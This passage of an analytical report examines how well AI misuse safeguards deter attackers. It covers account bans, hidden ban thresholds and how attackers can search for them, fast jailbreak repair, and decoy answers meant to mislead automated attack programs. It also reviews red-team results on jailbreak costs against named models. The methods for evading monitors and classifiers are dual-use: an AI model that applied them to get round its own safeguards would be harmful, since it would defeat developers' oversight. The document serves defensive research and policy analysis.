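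Independence is the weakest assumption. A trick that gets one query past the monitors may well get the next 99 past them too. If one attacker in ten has such a trick, the developer can't catch more than 90 per cent of attackers, however many queries an attack takes. Greenblatt accepts that the plan fails against someone who can consistently evade both the model's refusals and the monitors. To make this harder, he would use varied monitors, some of which see only part of each exchange, and rely on bans to stop attackers from practising. Attackers could still practise on a copy built from open-weight models, so he would let the developer's own testers do the same.

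The number of queries matters just as much. The chance of catching the attacker falls to 79 per cent with 30 queries and to 40 per cent with 10. Greenblatt acknowledges in a footnote that a few exceptionally good answers might be enough to be dangerous. This objection gets stronger as models improve, and it applies especially to experts, who may need help with only one or two steps.

Another problem is the number of attackers. If 200 people try and the developer catches each with probability 0.994, an average of 1.2 succeed. Greenblatt suggests a rule for this, such as closing the service or greatly strengthening the checks if the FBI has more than three open investigations.

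A well-resourced attacker could also spread the work across accounts. If 100 accounts each sent one harmful query, the attacker would lose about five accounts and get about 95 answers. The passport check is meant to prevent this, but a state can issue real passports. The plan may also drive biologists who fear a mistaken ban to a competitor with looser rules.

Greenblatt treats cybercrime differently because the harm comes mainly from volume. If the goal is to keep damage under $100 million, he suggests, a developer might be able to tolerate nearly 100,000 criminal queries. Bans would be less effective, though, because the developer can't easily require a passport check for its main product. He would estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks if that total passed a threshold.

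### Making success temporary

Fast repair reduces V, the value of a jailbreak to the attacker. Suppose a jailbreak is worth 1,000 for each day it works. If it lasts 100 days, V is 100,000 and the developer needs a penalty K of about 1,009 to deter the first attempt. If the developer closes it after one day, V is 1,000 and a K of 9.1 is enough. Repairing the jailbreak 100 times faster therefore reduces the required penalty by a factor of roughly 100.

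Without any penalty, the attacker is willing to make 146 attempts even if the developer repairs jailbreaks daily. To prevent the first attempt through fast repair alone, the developer would have to close a jailbreak within about two and a half hours.

This also assumes that the attacker can't simply find another jailbreak. A first success proves that the defence was weak. If the repaired version is just as weak against other methods, the attacker needs an average of 50 further attempts, including 49 failures. With K at 9 these cost

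50 + 49 × 9 = 491,

which is less than another day's access is worth. If the searches take no time, 100 days of access are still worth about 51,000 to the attacker, so daily repair has only halved V. With a K of 20, each search would cost 1,030 and the attacker would stop, even though they know that the defence is weak. Penalties and repair are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

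How far repair reduces V depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster who uses the system every day loses income as soon as the jailbreak stops working. Someone who needs months of advice to finish a project may lose nearly all the jailbreak's value if the developer repairs it early. But a person who wants one recipe has it within an hour, so later repair doesn't reduce its value.

### When it pays to wait for attacks

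A developer who relies on repair accepts that some attacks will succeed first. Böhme and Moore (2010) examine when this makes sense in a model called the iterated weakest link. In their main example, a system has 25 routes of attack, and the defender can pay to block each one. The attacker knows what each route costs and takes the cheapest one still open, provided it is profitable. The defender can only estimate these costs, but sees which route the attacker used and can block it before the next round.

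Here the defender, rather than the attacker, doesn't know where the system is weak. The table shows the best policy for a defender who can invest only once and for one who can invest again after each attack. Uncertainty is how far the true costs of the attacks tend to be from the defender's estimates.

| Uncertainty | Routes blocked, one chance to invest | Rounds with an attack | Routes blocked at the start, repeated investment | Rounds with an attack |
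|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven cheapest routes. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000 and each later one costs $1,000 more than the one before, so the twelfth costs $26,000. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and if the attacker gains the same amount, the twelfth route isn't worth using.

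With a little uncertainty, a defender who can invest again blocks fewer routes at first than one who has only one chance. It suffers more attacks but wastes less money, and its return on security spending is 53 per cent rather than 31. With a lot of uncertainty, a defender with one chance buys no protection, while one who can respond to attacks still finds some worthwhile. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are an unavoidable result of sensible spending. They also find that, at moderate uncertainty, large fixed costs make it worth blocking more routes in advance.

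Their account of British bank cards shows how repair can move attacks elsewhere. When banks began asking shoppers for a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops fell, but criminals started using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and stolen card details in purchases where the card wasn't present. The banks had expected some of this, but not so quickly.

Waiting is reasonable in the model because each attack loses the defender only 2.5 per cent of the value it is protecting. The model also counts only the defender's own losses, and Böhme and Moore note that governments may need to intervene when the losses fall on other people. These assumptions fit a jailbreak that helps someone send spam fairly well, but they don't fit one that helps someone start an epidemic.

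The defender also has to see the attack. A developer learns nothing from a jailbreak that leaves no trace, or from one an attacker is saving for later. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. The nearest equivalent for AI companies is red-teaming a model before release.

### How fast developers can repair

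The value of a repair depends on whether it stops only the reported jailbreak or a whole family of related ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six known jailbreak methods and three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked incoming requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each method and had another language model write 1,000 attempted variations per method. They then trained the classifier on these variations and on harmless requests.

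This cut the success rate of the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions the defence hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. With a classifier trained on the original examples alone, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the training included all the generated variations.

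In the running example, a fifteenfold reduction would mean that an attacker who kept modifying the old method would need 750 attempts on average to regain access. With K at 9, those attempts would cost about 7,500, far more than another day's access is worth. But the experiment tested modifications of known methods, not entirely new ones. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who understand the repair system might design attacks to exploit it. They consider rapid response inadequate on its own when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

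Later work has made repair more automatic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two updates, though in some cases it needed 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used in its commercial product since April 2026. It adapts a small classifier to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of staff time, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Within two months it had dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

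These are the company's own results, and the repair time appears to be measured only from when staff have confirmed the threat. Staff must also supply at least 30 examples. An attacker can use a jailbreak until it is repaired, and the time before anyone notices it may be much longer than the repair. Someone who uses a private jailbreak sparingly might never give the developer 30 examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates itself automatically, for example weekly or monthly, by searching for public jailbreak datasets and new research papers, so it would also have difficulty finding a jailbreak that its owner keeps secret.

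### A safety case built on effort

Clymer and colleagues combine refusals, bans and repairs in a single estimate of risk. They aim to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, the developer has to show that the expected harm from misuse stays below a chosen threshold.

The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-team members then try to get useful answers to them, in any order. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The results give an evasion-cost curve for each tester, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

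The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because repeatedly banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. In the main evaluation, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust this figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The procedure therefore measures part of K in hours.

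Next, the developer estimates how long novices would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call this the willingness-to-pay distribution, although novices pay in time. If f(t) describes how likely a novice is to stop after time t, and p(t) is the chance of success by then, the yearly risk is

a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The developer calculates this risk with no AI system available and again with the protected system. The difference is the uplift, meaning the extra harm that the system makes possible.

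Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing the novice down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. A novice who keeps trying eventually reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but many will have given up by then.

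In an invented example, half of novices stop after 4 weeks, 40 per cent after 12 and the rest after 40. The average novice works for 10.8 weeks. If each week adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.5 points with an unprotected model, the average novice succeeds 1.1 per cent of the time without AI and 5.4 per cent with it. Safeguards that double the time needed for every step reduce the chance of success with AI to 2.7 per cent. With ten attempts a year, the uplift from AI falls from 0.43 to 0.16 successful attacks a year.

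The developer continues testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to complete a project. They stress that the one-month figure is arbitrary, that the model's inputs are highly uncertain, and that the argument doesn't work when a few requests can cause great harm.

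The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000, and several of its steps fail for richer attackers. The red team must be more skilled on average than the people it represents. A company can easily hire testers better than novices, but it may not be able to hire a team better than a state's specialists.

Time is also a much weaker deterrent for an organisation. In the invented example, safeguards turn 40 weeks of work into 80. A lone novice willing to spend only 40 weeks gets half as far, but an organisation can finish on the original schedule by assigning a second person to get past the safeguards, and the extra salary won't deter it if the prize is large.

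The test of repairs has a similar limit. It updates the safeguards after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, because the experts in the example judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. A large team could use hundreds before the next daily update. If its members were experts who needed the model for only a few missing steps, they might finish well before the developer's month was over.

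## How long a hidden threshold stays hidden

Sceptics think attackers learn how strong a defence is by trying it. Whether this is so depends on how much each of the developer's responses reveals and how long that information stays true. A hidden threshold is the simplest case.

Suppose a company bans an account when its suspicious activity reaches a level T, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An attacker chooses a level of activity, x, for the account. They gain x if it is below T and nothing otherwise. An attacker who knows T operates just below it and gains 50 on average. One who doesn't know T expects

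x × (1 − x/100),

which is highest at x = 50, where it equals 25. Hiding the threshold therefore halves the attacker's gain.

### Fixed and changing thresholds

If T is the same for every account, this advantage soon disappears. The attacker runs the first account at 50. If the company bans it, the attacker runs the next one at 25, and if not, at 75. Each account halves the possible range of T, and after seven accounts the range is less than 1 wide. From then on the attacker gains nearly 50 per account.

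In this example, searching does not lower the attacker's expected earnings. Each level they test has an even chance of being below T, and the tested levels average 50, so the search accounts earn 25 each on average, as much as the best blind choice. The company bans three or four of the seven accounts, but losing them is a trivial expense at resellers' prices.

The company could change T for everybody from time to time. The table shows what an attacker can earn by searching with the first few accounts and then staying at the highest level that has proved safe.

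| Accounts the attacker uses before T changes | Average gain per account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 7 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 42.6 |
| 100 | 47.9 |
| T never changes | close to 50 |

Changing the hidden threshold every month would work fairly well against an attacker who uses one account a month, but it would barely affect one who uses a hundred.

If the company draws a separate T for each account, the attacker learns nothing about the next account's T from earlier accounts, and the average gain stays at 25. In terms of Kerckhoffs's principle, each T is a key, and the company replaces it with every account.

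But if each account keeps the same T for life, the attacker can search for an account with a high T. They can run each new account at 90, lose nine out of ten, and use the surviving one at 90 for as long as they like. To prevent this, the company also has to redraw T regularly for existing accounts.

Even then, the limit of 25 applies to each account, and an attacker who needs 1,000 units of activity can get them from about 40 accounts. They would need 20 if they knew every threshold, so secrecy only doubles what they spend on accounts.

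The company can do better by keeping the average threshold at 50 but drawing T so that an account at level x survives with probability 18.7/x, for any x between 18.7 and 100. Every level in that range then gives the attacker an expected 18.7, so knowing the odds doesn't help them choose. The company never bans anyone below 18.7, which is better for most ordinary users than the even spread. But it bans an innocent user at level 50 about 63 per cent of the time, rather than 50 per cent.

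### A new draw at every request

Randomness that changes with every request protects much less. If a request gets through with probability p, and the attacker can send it again, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 tries. The attacker can try again after each failure with almost no penalty, whereas an attacker who guesses wrongly about the hidden threshold loses an account.

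The same formula applies to accounts if the attacker needs only one success. Suppose a project requires a single burst of activity at level 90. Each account has a one in ten chance of surviving it, so an attacker with 22 accounts has a 90 per cent chance of finishing. A threshold redrawn for each account is therefore more useful against people who need steady access, such as fraudsters, than against someone who needs only one success.

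A company can make the random choice once for each account, so that resending a request gives the same result. To get a different result, the attacker then has to change the request or the account.

### What outsiders can learn from a classifier

A classifier's boundary is harder to find than a single number, because a request can vary in many ways at once. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many queries to a filter an outsider needs to find the allowed message closest to the one they want to send. The outsider starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the filter's description.

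Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, are learnable when the features vary continuously. The attacker can get as close to the best message as they like with much the same halving search as in the ban example, so greater precision takes few extra queries.

When each feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email, even determining whether one feature ever affects the result can be computationally intractable. But an attacker who considers all changes equally bad can still efficiently find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without understanding the whole filter.

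Some rules resist this kind of search. If a filter allows only two messages and the attacker knows the worse one, they can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. But such a filter would be useless to customers.

Lowd and Meek also tested their method on spam filters trained on Hotmail messages. With 1,000 common words to choose from, the attacker typically needed 10,000 queries against one type of filter and 25,000 against another. That many queries would give a defender many chances to detect the attack. If a company detected one query in 1,000 and closed the account each time, the attacker would lose about ten accounts over 10,000 queries.

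They left open what happens when the classifier is noisy or changes often. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) answered part of this question in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently copy it, because the attacker can use those decisions as training examples for the same learning method.

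They then let the defender choose at random between two classifiers for each input. The attacker's best copy now makes some mistakes, at a rate equal to

d × min(r, 1 − r),

where d is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree and r is the probability of using the first one. If they disagree on 10 per cent of inputs and the defender tosses a fair coin, the copy is wrong 5 per cent of the time. But two classifiers that are each 99 per cent accurate can disagree on at most 2 per cent of inputs, so the copy is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. In tests on email, the benefit of randomising faded as the defender trained both classifiers on more data and they became more alike.

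Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually either choose between the two classifiers with equal probability or always use the more accurate one. Choosing with equal probability is best against targeted attacks, while always using the more accurate classifier tends to be best against indiscriminate ones. They had expected the best policy to shift gradually towards the more accurate classifier as its advantage in accuracy grew.

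This work predates modern language models and assumes that attackers plan using a copy of the defence. An attacker doesn't need a copy if they can resend a message until the laxer classifier happens to check it.

### Practising on other models

Attackers can also learn without querying the system they want to attack. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) notes that requests developed against other models may also work on the target. Replaying one takes a single query. Hiding how the target responds to failed attempts doesn't help against an attacker who has already made those attempts on other models.

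In the ban example, suppose practice on a similar system shows that T lies between 40 and 60. The attacker can run the first real account at 40 and be certain to gain 40, compared with the 25 they could expect without practice. If a company shares a moderation supplier or public training data with its competitors, its defences are therefore likely to be less secret than it thinks. Practice is less useful against a threshold drawn separately for each account, because it reveals the odds but not the result of the draw.

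### Refusals and delayed bans

Companies can also limit what attackers learn by wording every refusal the same way, so that attackers can't tell which layer acted or how close a request came to succeeding. Attackers still learn whether the request failed, and seven yes-or-no answers were enough to find a fixed T. Uniform refusals are worthwhile mainly because more detailed feedback would help attackers more. A warning that an account was approaching its limit, for example, could reveal T without the attacker losing any accounts.

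Delaying bans slows the search. If each ban arrives a month late, testing seven accounts in sequence takes seven months. A richer attacker could instead run 127 accounts at evenly spaced levels and learn as much in one month. If the company also changes T every month, both attackers learn its value only after it has changed. A late ban is also harder to trace to its cause, because the account will have done many other things by then.

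However, an attacker who is over the threshold keeps getting answers during the delay, and these may be all they need.

### Answers that only look successful

A company can avoid that problem by replacing the refusal with a harmless answer that looks like a successful jailbreak. Soosahabi and Namsani model the effect on automated attacks, in which one program writes requests and another, the judge, picks out the answers to requests that seem to have worked. A person then checks some of those answers. The judge can easily recognise standard refusals, which helps it sort failures from successes.

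Suppose every request would produce a harmful answer without the defence. The defence misses 1 per cent of these answers, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of those it misses. Each attempt then has a 0.9 per cent chance of giving the attacker a success they can identify. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such success is about 99 per cent.

Now suppose the company sends false answers that fool the judge half the time. In 1,000 attempts, the judge will on average pick out 9 real successes and 495 false ones, so only 1.8 per cent of the apparent successes are real. An attacker who can check just one of them succeeds at most 1.8 per cent of the time, however many requests they send. With m checks, the limit is

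1 − (1 − 0.018)^m,

which is about 17 per cent for 10 checks, 83 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 250. False answers therefore limit an attacker only as long as checking is expensive.

In Soosahabi and Namsani's experiments, three automated attacks succeeded on 6 to 20 per cent of harmful requests when the system responded with refusals, and on at most 2 per cent when it responded with false answers. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar defence on a wider range of models. In the best case, the defence reduced an attack's success rate from 94 per cent to zero, but in another case it reduced a stronger attack's rate only from 79 to 69 per cent.

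These results partly reflect how the attack programs work. Many stop as soon as the judge reports a success, so one convincing false answer can end the attack. In Soosahabi and Namsani's tests, one program stopped after about 7 attempts on average, instead of 34 or more. Someone who knew about the false answers could tell the program to continue. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that also delays its replies to use up the attacker's time and computing power, which raises c.

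False answers may also harm innocent users. Zhao and colleagues have the model give them only when it would otherwise refuse, and report no loss of performance on a standard instruction-following test. But such a test provides little evidence about how false answers affect users whose legitimate requests would have been wrongly refused. A nurse who asks about overdoses and gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, whereas a plausible but useless answer could mislead her. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study this risk, and accept that clear refusals are sometimes necessary.

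### A theorem about misled attackers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, make a stronger claim in favour of misleading attackers. In their model, an attacker has a harmful intent and can disguise it with any of many skill combinations. The defender divides a limited capacity among pairs of intent and combination, and one unit is enough to stop every request from one pair. The attacker's value is the probability that a request gets through.

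Suppose there are 10 equally likely intents and 1,000 combinations, making 10,000 pairs, and the defender has a capacity of 5. The attacker always uses the least protected combination, so the defender gains nothing by leaving some combinations weaker than others. Spreading the capacity evenly stops 5 requests in 10,000, which gives the attacker a value of 0.9995.

Now suppose the defender makes one combination for each intent look weak by giving harmless false answers when the attacker tests it. The attacker then uses that combination for every real request with that intent. The defender can put one unit on each of five of these combinations and stop all requests for half the intents, which reduces the attacker's value to 0.5.

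Wu and colleagues prove that this defence is optimal under their assumptions, and report that it substantially weakened their test attack. But the proof assumes that the attacker puts every request on the combination that looks weakest. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the attacker expects fake weak points and can avoid them. If the defender has put all its capacity into those points, every request the attacker makes elsewhere will succeed.

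The attacker can also ignore the signals and choose one of the 1,000 combinations at random. The average protection they face is then 5/10,000, however the defender divides its capacity, so they succeed with probability 0.9995. No equilibrium can give them a lower probability than this, so the improvement to 0.5 depends entirely on the attacker believing something false.

The 0.9995 figure rests on the pessimistic assumption that learning to stop one combination gives no protection against similar ones. If each unit of capacity covered 100 combinations, the attacker who chose at random would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues also consider a more realistic version of the game, in which protection partly carries over and elaborate disguises make the answers less useful to the attacker.

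### Attackers who expect deception

Game theorists who study honeypots, which are decoy computers that imitate real ones, have considered attackers who expect deception. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes a game in which the defender never wants to reveal which systems are decoys, so the game has no separating equilibrium.

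Lying more often doesn't necessarily help the defender. According to *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (2017), if the attacker can't test a system, a defender who always lies does exactly as well as one who always tells the truth. An attacker who knows that every label is false can reverse it. The ability to test for decoys always helps the attacker, and sometimes helps the defender too. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, also find that deceivers can benefit from accurate detectors, possibly because attackers are more willing to believe a claim that has passed a test.

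False answers can therefore still protect an AI system when attackers know about them, because attackers then have to check their apparent successes. In the earlier example, an informed attacker gives an apparent success a 1.8 per cent chance of being real. If V is $100,000, a check is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $1,800. The attacker needs 56 checks on average to find a real success.

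Having to check each answer is a weak barrier when the answer is computer code, since the attacker can often run the code and see what it does. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases like this from their model. Testing a laboratory procedure can take weeks and use up scarce materials, so 56 checks might be more than even a determined group could manage. But a group that employs experts may be able to reject most false answers by reading them. A novice usually can't, so false answers probably protect better against novices than against well-resourced attackers.

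Real attackers may also be easier to fool than the equilibrium suggests. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of decoys in web applications against autonomous AI attackers. The decoys reduced successful break-ins by an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 to 5 of 40. Another attacker, ARTEX, reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five runs, it correctly labelled one item as a decoy but still reported a different planted secret as real.

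## What attacks on deployed safeguards have cost

The examples so far use invented values for q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c, its cost. Government testers and independent researchers have measured something close to both by attacking real systems and recording the hours or dollars they spent.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers systems released up to October 2025. The institute is a government body whose staff work with the leading AI companies, posing as attackers and trying to get answers that break the developer's rules. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

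Two of these systems, released six months apart, were tested for biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. Developing an attack took an expert about 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

The second system took longer partly because the expert had to invent a new attack, whereas a publicly known one worked on the first. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering that known attack. If the expert shared the seven-hour jailbreak, a second attacker could use it to break the system within minutes, until the developer blocked it. Hours of expert effort therefore measure the time the first attacker needs, and later attackers may need much less.

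Two systems are too few to establish a trend. Time is also a "pretty rough metric", as Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about the institute's work. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful help from it. Jailbreaking recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours.

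A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well its developer has protected it. In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to investment, for example in separate classifiers. An attacker can learn more about a safeguard from the developer's record and the subject of the request than from the model's ability.

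In the game with one attempt, a strong defence never fails, but the institute has not found such a defence. An attacker with the institute's skills should be unsure how long success will take, rather than whether it is possible. If an expert costs $200 an hour, the harder jailbreak costs about $1,400, which is little compared with a V of $100,000. Another fortyfold increase would bring the cost to $56,000, which might make an attacker with a V of $100,000 hesitate but is still less than 1 per cent of a V of $10 million.

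The institute's record may overstate what attackers can do to the same systems now. Its staff report the weaknesses they find and help developers fix them, so the public version may be better defended than the one they tested. But Davies also says that his team has met each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects dedicated adversaries to do the same.

A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it fails late enough. The institute cites outside estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Since V falls as open-weight models catch up, a safeguard may only need to hold for those months, while governments and companies prepare for the capability to become widely available. But seven hours is a tiny fraction of four months, so the safeguards in these tests would have provided almost none of that delay against expert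 attackers.

### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published a larger and more uniform test, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the same 1,500 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a collection of mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The researchers sent the attacks through the companies' programming interfaces and did not adapt any attack to a model's responses.

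The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one field, so one that worked only on cyberattack requests could count. Automated graders checked that each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

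| Model | Jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spending per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

If one attempt means trying one attack from the collection, these counts give rough values for q. Against Gemini, q is 0.018 for someone choosing at random, close to the 0.02 in the sceptics' example. For the expert it is 0.46, about 26 times as high.

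In that example, an attacker with a V of 1,000 who faces no penalty gives up after 146 failures. An otherwise identical expert with a q of 0.46 gives up after 10, by which point the expert would have broken a weak defence 99.8 per cent of the time. An expert therefore wastes much less effort on a strong defence but is much harder to deter from trying. The expected penalty needed to prevent the first attempt rises from about 9 to about 300.

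Random and expert attacks tended to succeed on the same combinations of field and vulnerable model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. The expert's advantage therefore did not come from finding different weaknesses, and an attacker can use a cheap random search to learn where expertise is worth paying for.

Repeating a request was much less effective. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, and counted it as a success if even one answer complied. For almost every request about chemical weapons or explosives, all the models refused all ten times. If each try had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. Random variation in these models' refusals therefore helped a persistent but unskilled user very little.

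### What the dollar figures count

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the total spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated how much an attacker would spend to find one reliable jailbreak. This estimate combines the price of each request, the number of attacks the attacker must try, and the number of requests needed to confirm that one works. It also gives less weight to similar jailbreaks.

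On this stricter measure, attacking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four fields where the random search succeeded, and attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. An attacker who tested every candidate in full, instead of discarding the unpromising ones early, would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of fields by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, prices a cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24, which makes cyber Grok's weakest field. On the stricter measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four fields at $206, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks resemble each other or barely pass the test. The ranking of models is more stable, and Grok remained cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini under all the assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

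In the technical results, neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, which contradicts the announcement's further claim that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field. The expert's attacks had produced ten such jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have improved that part of its defence. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. An attacker who had prepared for Grok 4.3 would therefore have lost little when SpaceXAI replaced it, except in biology.

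The biological result may undercount successful jailbreaks. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that the automated graders had missed a third of the successful biological ones, compared with about a ninth in cyber. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to pass. The misses can't have been spread quite evenly, since ten jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3, but the graders could easily have missed others.

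### What it means that two models held

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate with 95 per cent confidence that if one exists, an attacker using their random search would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The same figure appears for every model and field in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It therefore reflects how much they searched and doesn't show which of these defences is stronger.

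The result does rule out a defence as weak as Gemini's. If one random attack in 56 worked, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is less than one in 10 million. But if one in 1,000 worked, there would be a 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 would fail. An attacker who at first thought this weaker defence and a perfect one equally likely should still give the weaker one a 27 per cent probability after seeing the result. Since the toolkit can produce more than 100 million different attacks, a success rate of one in 1,000 would mean over 100,000 working jailbreaks.

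The test also left out attacks that adapt to what the model does, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, deliberately did not choose the hardest possible test, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's account of an interview with him. On 3 August, three weeks after the final round of testing began, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers had used a different attack, a universal jailbreak, to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had held in the test.

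The two companies' work made a meaningful difference. Timm and colleagues think the price of an attack reflects more than a year of building and testing layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. A price above $14,200 would use up about half the budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but it is 0.14 per cent of the prize for a criminal group whose prize, V, is $10 million.

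The leaderboard also affects attackers' beliefs. FAR.AI, rather than the developers, decides what to publish, so a company with a weak defence can't suppress its result. Attackers who read the leaderboard have strong evidence that two of the defences were weak in July 2026 and some evidence that the other two were stronger. Timm and colleagues withheld the details of the successful attacks from the public version and sent the full version to the companies first, which gave the companies a chance to make repairs.

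Attackers may choose the weakest model. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. Suppose help from Fable 5 would be worth $100,000 to an attacker and help from Grok $90,000. If Grok costs almost nothing to break, V for Fable is only about $10,000, the difference between the two. Weak safeguards at one company can therefore reduce attacks on another without making the public safer.

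### Sustained attacks

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan published newer results from its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 public tests that it funds itself. It built the tracker using what it learned from running public competitions to break AI systems, and more than 23,000 people have joined its community (Gray Swan, 2026). According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This supports the sceptics' claim that persistence works, but how strongly depends on how many attempts the attacks needed.

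The tracker gives clearer numbers for prompt injection, a related problem in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The victim is usually the user, so a defence against it isn't a safeguard in the sense used here. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3 per cent of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.16 per cent for Argon and 17 per cent for Nemotron.

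At a success rate of 0.16 per cent per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79 per cent of the time. This probably exaggerates the danger, because some cases may resist every attack in the test while others give way quickly. Even so, a safeguard's low failure rate over 15 attempts can be very misleading when the attacker can make 1,000.

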